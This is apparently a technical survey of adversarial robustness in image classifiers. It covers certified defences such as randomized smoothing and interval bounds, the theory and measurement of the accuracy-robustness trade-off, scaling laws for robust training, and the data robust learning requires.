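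The proof is based on the worst classifier $f$ for the defender among those that return the top label on 99% of the noisy copies. This is a linear classifier whose boundary lies directly in the path of the attacker's change, at a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the input 0.6 towards this boundary, the top label's share of the noisy copies falls from 99% to 87%, so it is still the majority label. The share reaches 50% only when the input reaches the boundary. Any other classifier with the same 99% does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

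Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates them from samples, which limits the radius the tester can certify. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the label's probability is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies that is about 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of about 1.9 when $\sigma=0.5$. A million copies would raise the maximum only to about 2.2. This limit applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label, whose true radius is infinite.

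On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly. Larger radii need more noise, which reduces accuracy. The classifier used for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, while the one used for 3.0 labelled only 44% correctly. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, whereas classifying it using 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

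An attacker may also be able to make a smoothed classifier give no answer. The prediction procedure abstains when the leading labels are too close to distinguish, and a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can cause this. The proof guarantees that the most likely label stays the same, but not that a small number of samples will identify it.

The certificate is much weaker against an ℓ∞ attacker. For an ImageNet image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 0.8/255, a fifth of the usual budget.

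The method is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies the same radius formula with 10,000 samples per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation, making certification nearly ten times as fast. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the best certified accuracy on ImageNet comes from methods that use diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise. These methods are slow, and the paper's own method runs 9 to 12 times as fast.

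### How much can be proved now?

Other proofs use no random samples, so they hold with certainty. One approach limits how fast a classifier's score can change. If a change of ℓ2 length 1 can never move the score by more than $K$, an input whose score is 5 above the boundary keeps its label under any change shorter than $5/K$. For the linear classifier with 100 weights of 1, $K$ is 10, which gives the limit of 0.5 found earlier.

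The simplest way to get $K$ for a deep network is to multiply the limits for its layers, but the product soon becomes too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a limit of 1.5 each give a $K$ of over 3,300, even if the network's score never changes nearly that fast. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from operations that preserve or reduce lengths, so that $K$ is 1. Its networks have up to two billion parameters, far more than earlier networks of this kind.

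Interval bound propagation instead calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take. It is fast but loses information. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit adds them and gets a range of 0.8 to 1.2, while another subtracts the second input from the first and gets −0.2 to 0.2. If the next layer adds the two results, the second input cancels out and the true range is 0.8 to 1.2. But the method keeps only the two ranges, and adding those gives 0.6 to 1.4. If the classifier is correct whenever this sum exceeds 0.7, no attack can succeed, but the method can't prove it because its lower bound is 0.6.

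*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combined interval bounds with adversarial training. The table gives the paper's own result for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and the best result in its comparison at 8/255, from an earlier network called SortNet. The ℓ2 results are from Hu and colleagues, who used extra generated training images for CIFAR-10.

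| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, the 22.4% is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019, but smoothing requires 100,000 runs of the network per image and leaves a 0.1% chance that a given certificate is wrong. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs change as the input changes, such as SortNet, have long held the record, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges.

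The gap between a network's tested and certified accuracy depends heavily on how it was trained. Melis and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to teach a second network of the same design, which they also trained to be easy to certify. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the first network had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The verification software could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the researchers estimated the network's certified accuracy at roughly zero. The second network had 53.7% clean accuracy, 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy.

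The second network's true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point, while the first network's could be almost anywhere between zero and 42%. It may well be close to 42%, given how well adversarial training has held up under attack, but nobody can prove it. Choosing the second network means giving up 20 points of clean accuracy for near-certainty about a slightly lower level of robustness. The loss is small on easier tasks. Croce and Hein's attacks left one MNIST model with 93.96% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and its developers had proved that it would keep at least 93.32%.

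The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is far below the best accuracy measured under attack, which had passed 66% by 2021. Some of this gap comes from the weakness of the proofs, and some from the restrictions placed on a network so that its robustness can be proved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines proof, large scale and robustness to the attacks that matter for deployed systems.

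### What a certificate covers

Certified accuracy is calculated on test images whose true labels the researchers know, but in use a classifier receives inputs without labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate gives only a distance within which the classifier's answer can't change, whether or not that answer is right.

An input that an attacker has already altered can still be certified as robust. Suppose a photograph of a cat is certified as "cat" up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, and an attacker changes it by 0.8, enough to make the classifier answer "dog". The altered picture may itself be certified as "dog" up to a distance of 0.2. Both certificates are valid, but the operator sees only the altered picture and its certificate, and can't tell from them that anything is wrong. The original certificate would guarantee the answer "cat" if attackers never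 exceeded 0.5, but that limit is an assumption of the threat model, which the proof can't establish.

Proofs about test images also don't extend to new ones. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where a proof covers the whole system rather than a list of examples. If a model's certified accuracy is 40%, roughly 40% of similar inputs will probably be safe within the budget, but each new input needs its own certificate.

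Certificates can help an attacker by ruling out changes that won't work. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker can skip any smaller change. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

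## How much accuracy does robustness cost?

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than ordinary ones do. *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 benchmark by Niklas Bunzel, measures this gap for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. It subtracts an ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered inputs from each robust model's. The gap depends on which ordinary model is used, so Bunzel tried several, including the best and the median published result for each dataset. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary model of the same architecture, because it comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training.

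| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Points behind the best ordinary model | Points behind the matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

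CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The last column is there because about half of the architecture matches are approximate. Bunzel used a related design where nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for a robust model's exact design.

For CIFAR-100, 14.0 is probably the better figure. *VanillaBench* lists one network with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points behind its matched baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is exactly the baseline for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, so it probably comes from the wrong dataset. The benchmark's most common CIFAR-100 baseline reaches only 80.75%.

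The averages also include old and weak models. The ten most robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, about half the average gap for all 98. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary result meanwhile rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to just under 14.

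Even in the matched comparison, many of the robust CIFAR models were trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary models didn't have. An ordinary model trained on the same extra data might be more accurate, in which case the matched gap understates the accuracy lost to robustness.

### A record that didn't last

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A stronger attack has since lowered the robust accuracy to 73.10%, according to RobustBench. The model combines an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal values. The stronger attack used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to calculate the gradient, much as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat thermometer encoding.

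Without MeanSparse, the same network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for them, so the plain network, which Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, also lists it first. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points of robustness but shows no gain under the stronger attack.

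The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where a stronger attack reduced a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leading model on RobustBench now has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports 78.8% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy for another MeanSparse network. The robust accuracy also comes from AutoAttack, and the two CIFAR results are good reason to expect a stronger attack to lower it.

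### A case where the cost is unavoidable

Robust models may be less accurate because nobody has yet found a good enough way to train them, or because no classifier could be both robust and as accurate as the best ordinary models. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task where the second explanation is correct.

Each input in their task has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 if the label is +1 or −0.03 if it is −1. The sign of a weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

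Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. Averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 or −0.03, which is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of the average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

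Tsipras and colleagues prove that nothing can combine the advantages of these two classifiers. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature is right. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker's budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

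The 19 is the ratio of inputs on which the strong feature is right to inputs on which it is wrong, about 950 to 50 in every 1,000. After an attack on the 950, their weak features point to the wrong label while the strong feature still points to the right one. On the other 50, left unaltered, the weak features point to the right label and the strong feature to the wrong one. The features disagree in the same way in both groups, so a classifier cannot tell an attacked input from an unaltered one.

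A classifier that follows the strong feature whenever the features disagree gets the 950 right under attack but the 50 wrong without one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only ten mistakes in 1,000, so it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of the inputs where the features disagree. Under attack, it therefore gets at most a fifth of the 950 right, which is 190 inputs, or 19% of the total.

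More data wouldn't help, because the argument applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the task. Adversarial training does lead a linear classifier to rely on the strong feature, which gives it 95% accuracy under attack but lowers its clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST digits. The attacked images probably helped as extra training data would. With more real examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than ordinary ones.

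### Are photographs like this?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 (about 54/255), while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031 (about 8/255). Test images were at least 0.220 away from any training image with a different label. Three other datasets gave similar results once the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

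They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs that can occur with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest input that can occur. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, the original input is less than $r$ away, and every input with a different label is still more than $r$ away. The nearest input therefore has the right label, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

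If the CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible pictures, an attack of 0.031 would leave a picture much closer to the original (at most 0.031 away) than to any picture with a different label (at least 0.181 away).

However, the classifier in the proof requires every possible picture and its label, and a developer has only a sample. A new photograph of a frog might be 0.5 from the nearest frog in the training set and 0.4 from the nearest bird. A classifier that returns the label of the nearest training image would then label the frog a bird, even though the frog is far from every bird. The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to learn it from a limited number of examples.

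A sample can also be well separated when its distribution is not, as in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, any two with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. This is over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, so the sample would pass the test that CIFAR-10 passed. Yet no classifier for that task can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on new inputs.

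Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured data rather than the underlying distribution, so their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new inputs. They argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They still conclude that the trade-off for images is "not intrinsic", a stronger claim than the distances alone can support.

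The proof also assumes that changes within the budget preserve the true label. The closest MNIST digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so by this measure a perfect classifier for the dataset could withstand an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. But to do so, it would have to keep the original labels even for some digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered enough for people to relabel them.

The two mathematical results are compatible, because one concerns classes that overlap and the other concerns classes that are well separated. The disagreement is over which case photographs resemble. Human perception is probably better evidence on this than distances between images. In the constructed task, an observer who knew everything about the distribution, but not that there had been an attack, would typically favour the wrong label at odds of more than a million to one. People who see a photograph altered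 by 8/255 still recognise what it shows, which suggests that photographs contain robust information about the label that a classifier could use.

Robustness may still reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on such features, in which case they will lose accuracy when trained not to use them. Some of the gap in *VanillaBench* may therefore be permanent, but no one has proved this for photographs, and the gap has been shrinking.

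### Two kinds of error

A classifier can fail under attack on an input that it already gets wrong, or on one that it gets right but that lies too close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this distinction to split the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

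The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the boundary within the budget. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so anyone can calculate it from the figures on RobustBench. The table lists it for five CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of about 8/255. TRADES is the training method that Zhang and colleagues developed from the formula, and MixedNUTS combines an ordinary network with a robust one.

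| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 12.9% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% | 15.1% | 31.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | 4.8% | 25.5% |

The TRADES network makes about two more natural errors and 11 fewer boundary errors per 100 images than Mądry and colleagues' network. The true boundary errors may be higher, because the robust accuracies come from attacks, which can miss some adversarial examples.

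Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two errors with inputs on a line from 0 to 1. If the budget is 0.1, the line has ten stripes, each 0.1 wide, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but every input is within 0.1 of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always assigns the same label has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%. The example is extreme because its budget is large enough for the attacker to move an input into a stripe where the other label is correct.

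TRADES training adds a separate penalty for each kind of error:

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which compares the answer on the unaltered input $x$ with the true label $y$. The second compares the answer on $x$ with the answer on $x'$, the altered version whose answer differs most. It penalises the classifier for changing its answer, whether or not the original answer was right, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry and colleagues' method has a single term, which compares the answer on the altered input with the true label.

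Developers can't minimise the two error rates directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced the counts with smooth losses and proved an upper bound on how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data and all classifiers.

The weight $\beta$ determines how much clean accuracy the developer gives up. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten values of $\beta$ and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Five of the results are below.

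| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each extra point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 15. Increasing it from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount but raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the entire range of weights, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST being an easier task.

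### Improving both at once

Changing $\beta$ trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but other changes can improve both. Bartoldson and colleagues' network beats the TRADES network by 9 points in clean accuracy and 21 in robust accuracy. It is much larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, so reducing the loss of accuracy took more computation and data.

Combining networks can also help. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy. Compared with the leading model, it is almost eight points more accurate on unaltered images and less than one point behind in robust accuracy. The robust figure comes from an attack that its designers adapted to it, and a different attack might lower it. If the figure holds up, most of the leading model's loss of clean accuracy on this dataset brings very little extra robustness.

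Yang and colleagues found evidence that much of the accuracy loss arises when a network classifies new images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was both accurate and robust on its training images, classifying 99.8% correctly when they were unaltered and about 93% under attack. On test images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The drop in accuracy on unaltered images was 16 percentage points, compared with only 6 for an ordinary network.

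They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on particular details. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, 2.6 points higher. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller; with a weight of 6, for example, clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points and robust accuracy by 3.7. With Mądry and colleagues' training method, dropout improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced robust accuracy. All of these robust accuracies are for a ten-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack would probably lower them.

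Researchers have tried many other remedies, such as giving more weight to training examples that the network gets wrong and adding unlabelled images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) reviews these efforts and still describes the trade-off as "hard to handle".

### How far does the boundary have to move?

Recent theory has made it clearer when a trade-off should occur. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) compares two ideal classifiers for a task with two labels. One is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more likely label and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. The other has the highest possible robust accuracy for a budget $\epsilon$. Both can have a decision boundary of any shape.

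They proved that, when the budget is small, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it may have corners. With a constant of 1, reducing the budget from 0.04 to 0.01 would lower the limit from 0.04 to 0.01 in the smooth case, and from 0.2 to 0.1 with corners. The real constant depends on the data and generally grows with the number of features.

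The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues, who contrast their own result with it, describe it as applying to linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the likelihood of each label varies continuously across the inputs, which isn't true when a strong feature can only be +1 or −1.

They also measure accuracy by the position of the boundary, and a small shift can cause many errors. In the task with 10,000 weak features, the typical input is only 0.03 in ℓ∞ from the boundary of the classifier that averages them. If this boundary moved by 0.06, the classifier would misclassify nearly every input with one of the two labels.

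A version of the result holds for finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features $d$, roughly as $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. With ten features, a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that is $10^{20}$ examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so the theorem can't predict how much accuracy a real image classifier will lose.

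A third paper from October 2026, Kumano's *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, identifies a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy that persists with unlimited data. It studies linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks used in language models. The network receives some labelled examples of a task as part of its input, then labels a new input without any change to its parameters. Kumano proves that adversarial training on many such tasks can bring the network as close as desired to the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks of the same type, which ordinary training generally can't do. But the adversarially trained network loses clean accuracy, however many tasks and examples it has.

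A version with two features shows why. The first feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of 0.2 or −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second predicts the label more reliably, since its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first. But it is much easier to attack, because its mean is close to zero.

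In Kumano's formula, the best weight for a feature with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$ (the square of the standard deviation) is

$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero when there is no attacker and rises with the budget. Without an attacker, the weights are 1 and 20, so the classifier relies heavily on the second feature. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, $\tau$ is about 0.3 and the weights are about 0.77 and 0.65.

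| Weights chosen for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 33% |
| Robust accuracy | 88% | 78% |

The classifier with the best robust accuracy loses nearly 11 points of clean accuracy, and no amount of data would recover them. This trade-off arises here only because the two features have different variances. If the variances were equal, $\tau$ would reduce both weights by the same proportion, so the boundary would not move and the same classifier would be best with or without an attacker.

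Kumano also trained more realistic transformers to tell pairs of image classes apart, then tested them on new classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. Clean accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the drop on Caltech-256 may be partly due to chance.

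## How much computation and data does robustness take?

Adversarial training is slow because the developer has to attack every batch of images before training the network on it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation for TRADES training with a ten-step PGD attack. Their unit is a forward pass, which runs the network once on an image. A backward pass, which calculates gradients, takes about one unit if it calculates them only for the image and about two if it also calculates them for the parameters.

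Counting a forward pass as one unit of computation and a full backward pass as two, an ordinary update takes three units. In adversarial training with TRADES, each of the ten attack steps takes a forward pass and an image-only backward pass, at one unit each, which makes 20 units. The attack also needs one forward pass on the unaltered image to get the output it is meant to change. The update itself takes six units, twice the usual number, because TRADES compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered images. The total is 27 units, nine times the computation of an ordinary update.

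### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would be enough to solve CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They carried out 238 training runs, using more than $10^{22}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total. The networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters, and the training sets had between 5 and 100 million artificial images of varying quality. The researchers then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

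$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second as $D$ grows. The third term, $E$, stays the same as either grows. The fitted value of $E$ is larger when the artificial images look less like real ones, and $B$ also varies with the quality of the artificial images.

According to the fitted law, a developer with more computation should increase network size and the amount of data at nearly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best network is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images. By this law, the previous record holder's network was too large for its training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation on a network less than a third of the size and raised robust accuracy from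 70.7% to 71.6%. With a larger budget of over $10^{21}$ FLOPs, they reached 73.7%, which is still the best result on RobustBench.

The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited artificial images as good as real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, nearly a billion times what their best network used. That much computation would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

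The law did well on two sets of artificial images that the researchers had left out of the fit, but a prediction nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run is much less secure. The ceiling also depends on including the constant $E$ in the formula. One of the paper's three fitting methods omits $E$ and, for one set of images, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, lower than the 0.55 or 0.56 that the other two predict for unlimited computation. The training runs alone therefore don't establish that there is a ceiling. The law also describes one training method and one family of networks, and a better method could follow a different law.

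No one seems to have refit this law since. The 2024 network's continued lead fits the prediction of slow progress, but it may also mean that nobody has devoted many more resources to the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in 36 image models. Attack success rates were about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and about 13 points lower with ten times as many parameters. But most of these models had no adversarial training, and the attacks used visible masks, corruptions and changes of style with no limit on size, so the results neither confirm nor contradict a law about small ℓ∞ changes.

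*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more favourable trend for language models that classify spam. It measures how much adversarial training a model needs before a standard attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The computation required grew roughly as $N^{0.6}$, more slowly than the computation used for the model's original training. As a share of that original computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is encouraging, but it concerns one narrow task and a fixed attack.

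### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacks had changed what the images showed, which might explain the predicted ceiling. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

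On average, the team members gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

This suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, and that 100% accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255. Changes of this size do leave most labels intact, as the earlier evidence showed, but an attack on a robust network searches for the exceptions. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a lecture audience agreed with the attacker's label for some images altered by 8/255. However, the audience chose from a short list of classes, and the paper was a defense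 of its authors' own method.

The study is too small to establish where the ceiling is. Its three labelers knew its purpose and don't represent the public, and they didn't label the 7,371 images that the network got right. They also mislabeled the unaltered versions of more than one in ten of the other 2,629 images, so some of their errors came from how small and blurry the pictures are. Attacking a different network would produce different images, perhaps with a different share of invalid ones.

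Human accuracy is also not strictly an upper limit, because the benchmark counts a network as correct when it repeats the original label, even if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. Some robust digit classifiers do this. Both figures are about 90%, which suggests a connection but could be a coincidence.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Artificial images help because robustness seems to require more data than ordinary accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple task in which each class's features follow a bell curve around the class mean.

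Suppose an input has 10,000 features and a label of 1 or −1. Each feature has a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 1 for one label and −1 for the other, but the learner doesn't know which label goes with which mean. Given one labeled example, the learner can use its features as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing their signs if the label is −1. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out across the 10,000 features, so the classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs.

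An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can move every feature against the sign of its weight, so the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling. The average score for the right label is about 10,000, and the attack lowers it by about 20,000, so the classifier fails on nearly every input. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights contain less noise. The attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier is right about 99% of the time under attack.

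Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the number of features $d$, but slowly enough that one example still suffices for 99% ordinary accuracy. They proved that robust learning then needs at least about

$$n\approx\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

examples, up to a constant factor. Below that number, no learning method can expect to do better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. With a fixed budget and 100 times as many features, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples, ignoring the logarithm. More computation can't make up for the missing data. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, no amount of data would have helped, whereas here a robust and accurate classifier exists and the learner only lacks the examples to find it.

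The extra data aren't always necessary. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for both kinds of accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

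Experiments on photographs fit the theory. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the same network design at 57.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside images and 65.9% with them.

Some of the benefit of generated images may not be real, however. Pan and Yao (2026) warn in *FastAT Benchmark* that hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the distinction between training and test data, which would inflate robust accuracy on the test set.

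### One attack step instead of ten

Using a weaker attack during training is the obvious way to save computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that training with the one-step fast gradient sign method worked if the attack started from a random point within the budget. Researchers had long dismissed training with this method because the resulting networks failed against PGD. With the random start, an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs.

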